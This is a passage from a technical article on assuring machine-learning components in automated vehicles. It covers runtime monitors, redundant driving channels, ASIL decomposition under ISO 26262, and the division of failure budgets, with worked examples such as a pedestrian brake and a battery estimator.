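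The 2022 paper applies this approach in a simulator to obstacle detection in Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system. It compares, in pairs, the outputs of the camera, the radar, the lidar and the sensor fusion, which merges the other three. Each of the six pairs has one test for missed or phantom objects, one for wrong positions and one for wrong classes, for a total of 18 tests.

The number of failures these tests can identify depends heavily on their reliability. If every test fails whenever one of the failures it covers is present, the tests can identify up to five active failure modes. If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, the number falls to three. If the only guarantee is that a test passes when everything works, the number falls to zero. Antonante and colleagues describe this last kind of test as the easiest to implement. A designer should therefore show that the tests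 meet the first condition before quoting the figure of five. The fused output also depends on the other three, so it is not a fully independent check, and an object that all the sensors miss will be missing from it too.

A car that slows down after any disagreement only needs to detect a fault, not identify the faulty module. In the paper, a simple rule that treats everything in the scope of a failed test as suspect performed well for detection. The car must identify the module if it is to keep driving with the remaining sensors. For identification, a probabilistic method trained on past failures was more accurate overall.

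In one simulated scenario, comparing sensor outputs reveals an object that one sensor missed, but not when both sensors miss it. A deer crosses the road, and the radar detects it but the camera doesn't. Because their outputs don't match, an alarm is raised 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car is travelling at 8.43 m/s and could stop in 1.4 seconds. As the deer gets closer, it leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's, but the lidar misses it too. The camera and lidar outputs now match, so the alarm stops until the deer comes back into the radar's view.

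If the car braked only while the alarm was active, it would release the brakes during this gap. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test should account for the fact that an obstacle that leaves the field of view is unlikely to have disappeared. The parcel-delivery cage is stricter, allowing only a human safety driver to release the brake after an emergency stop. In ten further runs of the deer scenario under different light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average of 7.54 seconds' warning. Ten runs of one scenario are little evidence of how often it would raise a false alarm in ordinary traffic.

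### Redundant driving channels

Some vehicles compare whole driving systems instead of individual sensors. Each system, called a *channel*, has its own sensors, perception and planner, but all the channels share the brakes and steering. Manufacturers originally added this redundancy to cope with faults. Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which test vehicles in California left automated mode, and found that functional insufficiencies caused five times as many of these cases as faults did. A second copy of the same channel has the same insufficiencies, so the channels have to differ.

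Different channels are hard to compare by voting because their plans can differ and still be safe. For example, one channel may plan to pass a parked van while another plans to wait behind it. Fu and colleagues propose a design pattern called Daruma, which checks each channel's trajectory against the other channels' models of the surroundings. It uses these checks and any detected faults to give each channel a safety score, and the scores determine which channel drives.

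Suppose channel A has missed a pedestrian and plans to continue, while channel B has detected the pedestrian and plans to brake. A's plan is safe in A's model but leads to a collision in B's. B's plan is safe in both models, so B should take control. However, the checks give the same results if B has detected something that isn't there, and the car then brakes unnecessarily. If both channels miss the pedestrian, all four checks pass and the error goes undetected.

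Mobileye's True Redundancy, as Fu and colleagues describe it, uses one channel with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. Another design lets the planner use only space that is free in both channels' models, so an obstacle in either model blocks the path. The Safety Shell algorithm calculates the last moment at which each channel can still intervene safely and uses these times to choose a channel.

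There is still little evidence to guide the choice of channel. Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems (Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot) through the same simulated scenario. Their results suggest that switching at the right moment to another channel, even a less advanced one, can compensate for an insufficiency. They did not test whether an automatic arbiter would find that moment, and left this to future work.

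A single network can resemble this arrangement without offering the same protection. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose using a separate encoder for each sensor type and combining the results in a shared internal representation. They compare this separation to the ISO 26262 requirement that redundant subsystems be free of common-cause failures. However, their implementation projects the lidar data onto the camera image and processes the merged data in a single network. An error in the calibration or in that network can then affect both sensors' contributions, and a monitor has no separate lidar result to use for comparison. They leave verifying independence to future work.

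Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend diversity to reduce the trust needed in any one learned component. They also warn against assuming that failures are independent, and advise teams to base estimates of correlation on experiments where possible. A team that uses separate channels to justify lower ASILs also cannot assume that the channels fail independently.

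### What Waymo and NVIDIA describe

The choice of observation point is more urgent for *end-to-end* driving models, which NVIDIA's safety report describes as unified models that take in sensor input and produce trajectories. If such a model produces no intermediate list of objects, a monitor can observe only the sensors, the activations, a second channel, the trajectory and the vehicle's motion. The following descriptions are the companies' own statements and give few details of how the checks work.

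Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned foundation model that keeps readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, alongside its internal representations. Waymo says these readable results make it possible to validate correctness and safety while the car drives. A separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories the learned driving model produces.

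Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as independent and "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate.

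According to Waymo's 2025 post, the part of the foundation model that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, an object that the foundation model misses could be missing from both the plan and the check. In the two posts, Waymo does not say what other information the layer uses. The layer is itself AI-based, so it also needs the kind of failure analysis that its developers apply to the driving model.

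NVIDIA pairs two complete driving stacks. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end AI system with a parallel classical safety stack, which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. A diagram in a product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, shows the vehicle's control receiving either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The diagram also includes a modular stack, safety guardrails and a block for anomalies and uncertainty. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks" but does not explain them.

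In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler of the two stacks when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026*. If the switch depended only on the learned model's confidence, it would not react to a pedestrian whom the model had confidently missed. The parallel stack could still reveal the error if the evaluator also compared the two plans. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* adds that NVIDIA's robotaxi platform includes rule-based functions that monitor AI models and keep them within defined limits.

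### Close to the model or close to the brakes

Engineers disagree about which end of the signal path should have the main monitor. Those who favor monitoring near the model argue that an early warning leaves time for a mild reaction, and that the monitor can use information a simple distance sensor lacks, such as whether an object is a pedestrian. For these reasons, Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should express the safety objectives for camera perception in terms of the model's input, activations or output.

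However, a monitor trained on the same data as the function it monitors may have the same blind spots. Learned monitors also have a mixed record. Ferreira and colleagues cite their own earlier comparison, in which several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the original papers.

A check near the actuators is simpler, and engineers can specify it fully. The same braking-distance rule applies whether the planner, the network or a software update caused the dangerous plan, and it does not have to change when the network is retrained. However, the check reacts later and usually relies on the same perception as the planner. This reliance is the decisive weakness for the pedestrian brake, because a braking-distance rule cannot account for a pedestrian missing from the list of detected objects.

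Much of the disagreement is about where the monitor gets its information. A trajectory check with its own lidar data avoids the detector's blind spots even though it sits near the brakes, while an autoencoder near the camera may reproduce them. But the monitor still has to interpret the independent data. A simple lidar rule cannot reliably distinguish a child from a large cardboard box, so it brakes for both, and better classification would probably require another learned model with its own failures.

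Some designs therefore combine the two positions. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from a perception failure that another monitor has detected. It generates plausible versions of the real scene and estimates how much riskier the planned trajectory is in those versions than in the scene the car perceived. The car would not react to failing to detect a person far from its path. The method still needs a faster implementation because it queries a model that predicts how road users will move.

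A simpler combination matches the strength of the reaction to the strength of the evidence. If only the radar reports an object in the path, the car can slow from 50 to 40 km/h while it waits for confirmation. Its braking distance at 8 m/s² then falls from 12 metres to just under 8 metres. If the object turns out to be a phantom, the driver behind has to react only to a gentle slowdown instead of an emergency stop.

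## Assigning integrity levels to the function and the monitor

After adding monitors, the team has to decide how rigorously to develop each one and how much rigour the learned function still needs. In the robotaxi version of the pedestrian brake, the requirement to brake for a pedestrian carries ASIL D. The usual methods for ASIL D software do not work on a neural network, so developers try to move as much of the requirement as possible to a simpler monitor. ISO 26262 provides ASIL decomposition for dividing requirements in this way, but a learned function and its monitor often fail to meet the conditions for using it.

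### The rules of decomposition

The first edition of Part 9, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), permits the following splits.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A; B and B; D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A; C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A; B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

A team may always choose higher levels than these. It writes the original level in brackets, so ASIL B(D) means a requirement developed to level B that helps to prevent an ASIL D hazard. The brackets also distinguish QM(D), the lower-level part of a split ASIL D requirement, from plain QM, which is assigned when the hazard analysis finds little risk. A team may split a requirement more than once. For example, ASIL D can become C(D) and A(D), and C(D) can then become B(D) and A(D).

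A second edition replaced this text in 2018. BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the British publication of that edition, has a decomposition clause with the same title and adds annexes with example architectures and a framework for identifying dependent failures.

Each of the two new requirements must fulfil the original one by itself. Suppose a camera covers pedestrians ahead of the car and a radar covers those approaching from the side. Neither sensor alone fulfils the requirement to brake for pedestrians, so both keep ASIL D.

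The two elements must also be sufficiently independent, or both keep the original ASIL. Two copies of the same software are generally not independent enough, because they contain the same mistakes and can fail together. Besides such common-cause failures, developers have to rule out cascading failures, in which an error in one element spreads to the other, as when the network's software overwrites the monitor's memory.

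Isolation mainly helps against cascading failures. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that runs the learned components and the safety-critical functions in two separate domains on one chip, under a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated parts. This protects the monitor from a crash in the learned components' domain, but not from glare in a camera that both use.

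The same limit applies to some formal guarantees. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer can use information from the learned layer and keep its guarantees, provided that the functions involved are independent. The paper's example is lane detection and obstacle detection, which use the same sensor inputs but do not depend on each other's outputs. An error in one therefore does not spread to the other, but low sun can still impair both because they share sensor inputs.

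Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures, and it generally cannot lower the integrity level of the element that selects or switches between channels. In a car with several driving channels, the arbiter that chooses between them therefore stays at ASIL D even if each channel has a lower level.

Switching off a faulty element is often not enough to make a vehicle safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out a tacit assumption in ISO 26262 that a vehicle is safe once it has detected a fault and switched the function off. But a robotaxi in the middle of a junction still needs to detect pedestrians. Where switching off does not prevent the hazard, ISO requires developers to show that the independent elements are sufficiently available. A monitor that disables the detector therefore needs a fallback that can stop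 the car without hitting anyone.

*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by participants in the development of ISO 26262, reports that some companies use decomposition in ways that do not fully match its intent. This may be because designers build systems from the bottom up, using components that already have an ASIL, and add the levels together. However, two ASIL B sensors from a catalogue make an ASIL D system only if both fulfil the same requirement independently.

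### A strict monitor over an ordinary function

When one of the two elements is a safety mechanism, ISO recommends giving it the higher integrity level, because safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they protect. The function must still receive its own safety requirement, at its own level. If the split is D and QM, ordinary quality management can be enough for the function.

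This leads to the most common pattern for machine learning, a QM network under a simple ASIL D monitor. Engineers also call this pattern a safety cage or safety envelope. After workshops with Swedish automotive experts, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) recommended it in *Safely Entering the Deep*. They had concluded that ISO 26262 largely contradicts the nature of deep neural networks, since techniques such as source code reviews and exhaustive coverage tests do not apply to millions of learned weights.

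This division works well for a lane-keeping system with a driver at the wheel, an example described in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). The driver cannot control an extreme steering movement, so preventing one requires an ASIL D mechanism. A limiter on steering force can do this without cameras or information about the lane's position. It still allows moderate errors, but the driver can correct those, so the network is usually assigned QM. The developers can then use road tests to show that the network loses the lane no more than, say, once in 1,000 hours.

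Werling and colleagues give the moderate error a controllability of C1. At severity S3 and exposure E4, the ISO 26262 table still gives ASIL B for C1, so a QM rating also requires a lower severity or exposure.

The pattern also fails when the driver is no longer the fallback. The framework comes from BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. Nobody corrects the moderate errors in such a car, and no simple limiter can recognise them. The perception components therefore must meet demanding requirements on both faults and performance.

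Skoglund and colleagues require that the monitor be able to intervene in every failure mode. This follows from ISO's rule that each element must fulfil the requirement by itself. If a monitor catches only some hazardous errors, the function remains responsible for the rest of the requirement. Since ISO has developers split each requirement individually, a team can first divide a broad requirement into cases and then decide on each one. For the robotaxi at 50 km/h, the result might look like this, with illustrative levels.

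| Requirement | Can the monitor fulfil it alone? | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for a visible pedestrian 30 m ahead | Yes, if the radar is reliable enough | Monitor D(D), detector QM(D) |
| Brake for a pedestrian who appears 20 m ahead | No, it reacts too late | Detector keeps ASIL D |
| Do not brake hard for a phantom | Yes, by limiting the braking until another sensor confirms the object | Monitor C(C), detector QM(C) |
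| Distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist | No, simple radar cannot tell | Detector keeps its original level |

The second row leaves the network with a level nobody knows how to reach, so the team has to change the design. Lowering the car's speed may be enough. The monitor and brakes in the earlier example need 0.7 seconds to respond, and the car then brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h it stops after almost 22 metres, but at 47 km/h it stops within 20. The monitor can then fulfil the requirement alone, and the detector's part falls to QM(D). For a pedestrian who appears 10 metres ahead, the car would have to drive at about 29 km/h.

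The first and third rows also conflict. A limit on braking prevents the car from braking hard for an object that isn't there, but it can delay the stop for a real person whom only the radar has detected. Because the limiter can cause the ASIL D hazard, developers have to treat it as an ASIL D element even though they added it for an ASIL C requirement.

Some proposals assign the levels the other way round. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) pairs an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. Under the permitted splits, if the monitor is B(D), the learned component must meet at least B(D). Developers still have to bring a neural network up to an ASIL, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

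### The battery estimator

In their battery study, Skoglund and colleagues give the neural estimator voltage, current and temperature as inputs, while its monitor reads only voltage and temperature. The most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the car may then overcharge the battery, which can release gas into the passenger compartment or start a thermal runaway.

They treat the estimator as a sensor and start from the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors: values outside the valid range, a constant offset, values stuck within the valid range, and oscillation. ISO 26262 also lists measures against these failures. They assign each measure to the monitor or to the network as follows.

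| Failure mode | Measures at the monitor | Measures at the neural estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | Rationality check | Check of the input range |
| Offset | Comparison of redundant inputs; correlation between sensors; rationality check | Test patterns |
| Stuck within the valid range | Comparison of redundant inputs | Observation during operation; test patterns |
| Oscillation | Correlation between sensors | Observation during operation |

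Every failure mode has measures at both the neural estimator and the monitor, so the monitor does not take over any of them completely. Under the study's condition, the estimator therefore keeps some of the safety requirements. Conventional tests can provide the evidence for the monitor's measures, but the estimator's measures need the process that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts for AI.

The experiments tested how the estimator reacts to a stuck bit in one of its inputs. Its recurrent network processes a sequence of 300 earlier measurements for each estimate. The software first scales each measurement to between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number. Skoglund and colleagues fixed one bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from undamaged data. They repeated this for bits 3 to 64 of each input.

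Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. How badly a fault distorted the data did not predict the size of the error. For example, bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most of all but changed the estimates least. Engineers therefore cannot tell how dangerous a sensor fault is from the input alone, because they do not know how heavily the network weights each input.

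The effect also depended on the state of charge. With a bit stuck at 1, faults had their largest effect in these ranges:

| Input | Most sensitive bit | State of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% |
| Current | 12 | Above about 73% |
| Temperature | 12 | Below about 33% |

The number format explains much of this. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude. Bits 3 to 10 were already 1 in the undamaged data, so fixing them at 1 changed nothing. If the scaled voltage is 0.4, fixing bit 11 at 1 quadruples it to 1.6, which is outside the valid range, so a simple range check would catch it.

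Bits stuck at 0 are harder to catch. Fixing bit 3 at 0 reduces a reading to almost zero, which is still within the valid range. A voltage near the bottom of its range suggests an almost empty battery, so this fault could well make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous direction. The study reports the size of the deviations but not their direction, so it does not show whether this happened. It also used only discharge data, although the hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues argue that the results are illustrative for charging too, since an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge carries over into the next charge.

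Whether the monitor would help depends on where the fault is. If a bit sticks in the estimator's copy of the data, the monitor still reads the correct voltage and can intervene. If the voltage sensor, which supplies the estimator's most important input, sticks at a low value, both the estimator and the monitor receive the wrong reading. The monitor must then rely on temperature alone, and the battery may already be overcharged by the time it heats up.

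The team could give the monitor its own voltage sensor. Otherwise the shared sensor has to meet the original ASIL, since its failure can defeat both elements. The experiments covered only the estimator, so they cannot show which option is better. Skoglund and colleagues leave the effectiveness of the monitor to future work.

### Hands-off driving on the wrong road

A learned function can also be rated QM from the start, without decomposition. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm warn against concluding that such a function is harmless. Their example is a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and uses a perception module to decide whether the car is on a suitable road.

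Suppose the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway and the module wrongly locates it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates this as S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. Because the analysis makes the driver responsible for using the feature only on suitable roads, it defines no safe state.

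The ISO 21448 analysis gives the same severity and controllability. Because harm is possible and drivers cannot always prevent it, the developers have to assess the residual risk, even though low exposure kept the hazard at QM.

The QM rating is also fragile, because changing E2 to E3 or C2 to C3 would raise it to ASIL A. The case for C2 assumes that drivers usually manage to intervene, yet Abbaspour and colleagues say that drivers may not know where hands-off driving is allowed. They are also wrong to suggest that a hazard with a severity or controllability of 1 has no counterpart under ISO 26262, since S3, E4 and C1 together give ASIL B.

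To reduce the risk, they start from the requirement that the system use diverse sensing to confirm that the car is within its operational design domain. They refine this into nine requirements on the perception module by considering desirable properties of the AI, the safety analysis, known insufficiencies, and measures inside and outside the car. The first four requirements concern the module's design and performance, and the other five its monitoring.

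| No. | Requirement, shortened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine GPS, camera and radar to confirm the location | Design for performance |
| 2 | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors of up to 5 m, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather | Performance |
| 3 | Classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours | Performance |
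| 4 | Vary by no more than 2% in accuracy between regions and conditions | Performance |
| 5 | Compute a confidence score at least five times a second; below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 ms | Monitoring |
| 6 | Check camera calibration and GPS drift every ten minutes; recalibrate or switch sensors if the drift exceeds 10 m | Monitoring |
| 7 | Compare the position with the map; after more than 3 m of drift in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less | Monitoring |
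| 8 | Reweight the sensors if one delivers no data for 200 ms; restrict speed if confidence stays below 0.75 for 100 ms | Monitoring |
| 9 | Update the map every 24 hours; otherwise do not drive in full autonomy without a verified offline map | Monitoring |

Most of the monitoring happens inside the module being monitored. In requirement 5, the module calculates its own confidence score. If it wrongly places the car on the motorway with high confidence, the check does not trigger, although this is the error that the analysis started from. Requirement 7 compares the map with the module's own position estimate, so a consistently wrong position can pass the check. Under ISO's rules, these checks do not justify a lower integrity level for the module because they are not independent of it.

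A separate component could decide whether to offer the feature, perhaps only when the map position and an independent reading of the road signs agree. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend cautious activation logic and cross-checks between sensors, but none of the nine requirements assigns either to a component outside the module.

The figures are illustrative. The paper presents the requirements as a proof of concept and simply assumes that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Anyone who reuses them should first resolve several inconsistencies:

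- At five classifications a second, the module produces 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 errors, but requirement 3 also allows only one false classification.
- Requirement 2 covers GPS errors of up to 5 metres, and the check in requirement 6 reacts only above 10. A constant error of 8 metres falls between them, and requirement 7 looks for a growing error.
- At a confidence of 0.77, requirement 5 calls for a safe state while requirement 8 does nothing. If both use the same score, the milder reaction never comes first.
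- Slowing to 10 km/h on a motorway creates a hazard of its own, which needs its own rating.

Abbaspour and colleagues propose comparing the measured risk with a target, for example at most one undesired event in a million kilometres, and tightening the requirements until the system meets it. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one in 1,000 kilometres. The system then meets the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event, which the developers would have to show.

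### Alternatives to a monitor

If no monitor can fulfil the requirement alone, the learned component must achieve its integrity level another way. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) compare five design concepts. They rate each concept from 0 to 3 on development work, hardware cost, difficulty and the work after retraining, then add up the ratings; a lower total is better.

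| Concept | Main requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent monitor | Monitor developed to the original level | 7 |
| Redundant learned components | Three or more, with diverse designs | 11 |
| Assessed development process | Explainable and well-documented training | 7 |
| Measured failure rate | Dangerous outputs below a set limit | 5 |
| Proven in use | Long record with an unchanged component | 5 |

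The choice should not be based on the total scores. Proven use ties for the best score, but it forbids retraining and requires a long service record, at least a year under the cross-industry standard IEC 61508, which a new function lacks. Morikawa and Matsubara themselves call the monitor the most applicable concept in practice, despite its middling score.

They say the learned component can count as non-safety-related if it has an independent monitor. ISO's text does not go that far, since it gives the function a safety requirement even at QM(D). They require an analysis of common causes and cascading failures, but do not mention the condition that the monitor must cover every hazardous failure mode. Without that condition, a team could apply the pattern to the pedestrian brake and make neither the function nor the monitor responsible for late detections.

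The concept of redundant components is based on an idea from hardware safety. ISO 26262 treats three or more simultaneous, independent hardware faults as so unlikely that they need no safety measures. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest treating simultaneous wrong outputs from three different networks the same way. They acknowledge that networks may never fail as rarely as hardware parts do, and that each network may still need the original ASIL's measures against development mistakes, because only decomposition can lower the level.

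The measured failure rate comes from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors on machinery. The probability P of an acceptable output must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour that the system relies on the component. For SIL 3, the second-highest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, the specification permits fewer than 2.5 dangerous outputs in 100 million demands. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, a team would need about 120 million independent test cases without a single dangerous error. For a pedestrian detector, that is hardly feasible without first reducing the requirement through redundancy.

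### Faults and insufficiencies

Decomposition was first used for faults, and there are good reasons to doubt that it works for neural networks. ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance, and its ASILs are based on the assumption that careful work removes mistakes. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with a distance error of at most one metre. No current perception system always meets this requirement, and new conditions will keep producing errors even as developers fix the ones they find.

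A pedestrian detector developed to B(D) without any programming mistakes still misses some pedestrians, which undermines the rule that each element must fulfil the original requirement by itself. Read strictly, the rule excludes any element with a known error rate, including the radar. Werling and colleagues report that, using only the methods in ISO 26262, they could not determine how to validate the safety concepts the standard calls for when the sensors are noisy.

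Under ISO 21448, insufficiencies should not be treated as faults because the two call for different measures. Werling and colleagues accept that the measures differ but object to having two separate frameworks. They argue that much of the development work is the same, and that coordinating two frameworks takes effort and can leave gaps in responsibility. Their framework therefore handles faults and insufficiencies together and estimates the remaining risk statistically.

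Two other papers extend parts of the method. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) widens the analysis of dependent failures to include the kind of technological shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) divides a validation target, the performance that tests must demonstrate, among redundant channels. It allows this only if the channels share no failure modes, such as identical functional deficiencies, or if the statistical model accounts for the dependence.

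The logic of redundancy and independence thus applies to insufficiencies as well, but ASILs A to D do not. Suppose the radar monitor meets every ASIL D development requirement, and the radar detects 90% of the pedestrians that the camera misses. Meeting those requirements gives good grounds to believe that the software compares the camera's and radar's lists correctly. It doesn't help the monitor catch the other 10%, because those pedestrians never appear in the radar's list.

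The safety concept should therefore give each element both an ASIL for its implementation and a performance figure, such as a miss rate or diagnostic coverage. A reviewer who finds only the ASIL cannot tell whether the split is safe. A detector at QM(D) also needs a performance figure. It may be exempt from the strictest development rules of ISO 26262, but if the monitor's coverage is incomplete, the detector's miss rate still affects how many pedestrians the car hits.

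### Whether two learned channels are independent

Some teams would rather split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B(D) requirements and assign one to each of two learned detectors. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) describes using several sensors and algorithms in parallel to arrive at reasonable requirements for each component, since it is then "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". Whether the split is sound depends on how often the detectors fail together.

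Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between the errors of image classifiers, varying the training data, network structure and starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation was close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the networks always fail together. For two networks with the same low error rate, this means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong in about 60% of cases.

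They also tried training the networks to be independent with a special objective, which reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Using different sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently. The team simulated these by showing each network a different side of a three-dimensional digit. The group still performed worse than independent networks would have.

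The experiments used small academic datasets of handwritten characters and tiny photographs, so the figure of 0.60 does not transfer to pedestrian detectors. They do refute the assumption that training networks separately is enough to make them independent. Morikawa and Matsubara accept different models, data and development teams as a form of diversity, and Gottschalk and colleagues varied two of these three but did not get close to independence. Ambiguous images are a plausible reason, since a badly written digit is hard for every network, and a half-hidden pedestrian would be too.

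*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) concludes from the available performance data that a single learned channel cannot meet the hazard rate for SIL 3 in driverless freight trains. It proposes two channels, preferably with conventional image processing in one of them. If both report an obstacle, the system uses the shorter distance, and if they disagree for too long, it signals an error. The paper also allows two differently trained networks, but it requires a statistical test of independence for either design.

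A conventional channel makes it less likely that both detectors have learned the same false pattern, but both can still fail because of something in the scene, such as fog or a van hiding a person. Fu and colleagues argue for different driving channels on the hypothesis that some channels sometimes have insufficiencies when others do not. Their illustration includes a moment when all the channels have insufficiencies at once. The hypothesis is enough to justify a second channel, but it is weaker than the independence that decomposition requires.

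For the pedestrian brake, two camera networks are a poor basis for a B(D) and B(D) split, however different their training. A camera and a radar with separate processing are a better basis, but the team should check whether they justify the split under each triggering condition. Low sun blinds the camera but not the radar. Heavy rain can weaken both, so each would keep ASIL D in those conditions unless the team excludes them from the operational design domain. The team also has to repeat the analysis after retraining, because a new version of the detector may miss the same people as the radar does. Another participant in the interview study warned that a change to a learned model can drastically affect other parts of the system.

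## Dividing the failure budget in numbers

If every element has a performance figure as well as an ASIL, the vehicle-level risk these figures imply together must be acceptable. For cars that let the driver look away, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk criterion down to component performance, but Werling and colleagues point out that it is vague about how to do this. The calculation is short, and most mistakes come from the figures teams put into it.

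### The sum over failure modes

During one encounter with a pedestrian, the probability that a hazardous error gets past the monitor is

remaining probability = Σ pₖ × (1 − cₖ)

The sum runs over the failure modes k. The function makes a hazardous error of kind k with probability pₖ, and the monitor's diagnostic coverage for that kind is cₖ. An "error" here is a whole dangerous pattern, such as the 19 missed frames that Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive, not a single bad frame. The failure modes should be mutually exclusive so that no encounter is counted twice. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* separates failure modes this way for a learned component that confirms signs for an aircraft's proximity alert. Its fault tree splits the component's malfunction into false confirmations and failures to confirm, and lists random hardware failures separately.

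Burton states a similar condition as a set of targets. In simplified form:

if Eₖ ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ ≥ DCₖ for every error class k, then infer 1 − λ ≥ AC

Eₖ is a measured property of the model, such as its success rate on partly hidden people, and VTₖ is the target for it. OTₖ is the share of errors of class k that the measures during operation detect, and DCₖ is the share they must detect. If all the targets hold, developers may infer that the system's success rate, one minus its failure rate λ, reaches the acceptance criterion AC. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" that good evidence should keep small, and gives no rule for choosing the targets. The sum provides a rule where VTₖ limits an error probability. Any combination of targets is then acceptable if the total stays within the budget, so a team can compensate for a weaker function with a better monitor, or the reverse.

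The failure budget comes from the acceptance criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how ISO 21448 derives this criterion for needless emergency braking. Such braking should be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. Analysts divide the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, then apply a safety factor. With 500 billion kilometres and 250,000 collisions, for example, the limit before the safety factor would be one needless braking event per 2 million kilometres. Failing to detect a pedestrian causes a different kind of harm, so it needs a separate budget.

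The following figures for missed pedestrians are invented. If the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ misses per hour and the car has one relevant encounter with a pedestrian every 100 hours, the budget is 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter.

| Failure mode | Error probability | Coverage | Remaining probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent detection | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Missed in every image | 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 10⁻⁶ |
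| Misplaced | 10⁻⁴ | 0.95 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is within the budget. Intermittent detection is the most frequent error but accounts for only a quarter of what remains, while misplaced pedestrians account for more than 60%. Halving the misplacement errors would therefore help more than halving the intermittent ones.

If the radar catches only 90% of the pedestrians whom the camera misses in every image, rather than the assumed 99%, that row rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and the total of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ exceeds the budget of 10⁻⁵. Even perfect monitoring of misplaced pedestrians would only reduce the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The developers could bring it back to exactly 10⁻⁵ by cutting the probability of a persistent miss from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, but this would make the requirement on the network more than three times as strict.

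### Why an average coverage misleads

The rows generally cannot be replaced with one average error probability and one average coverage figure. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows that the product of two such averages differs from the true value by a covariance, which measures whether the monitor does worse in the situations where the function errs more.

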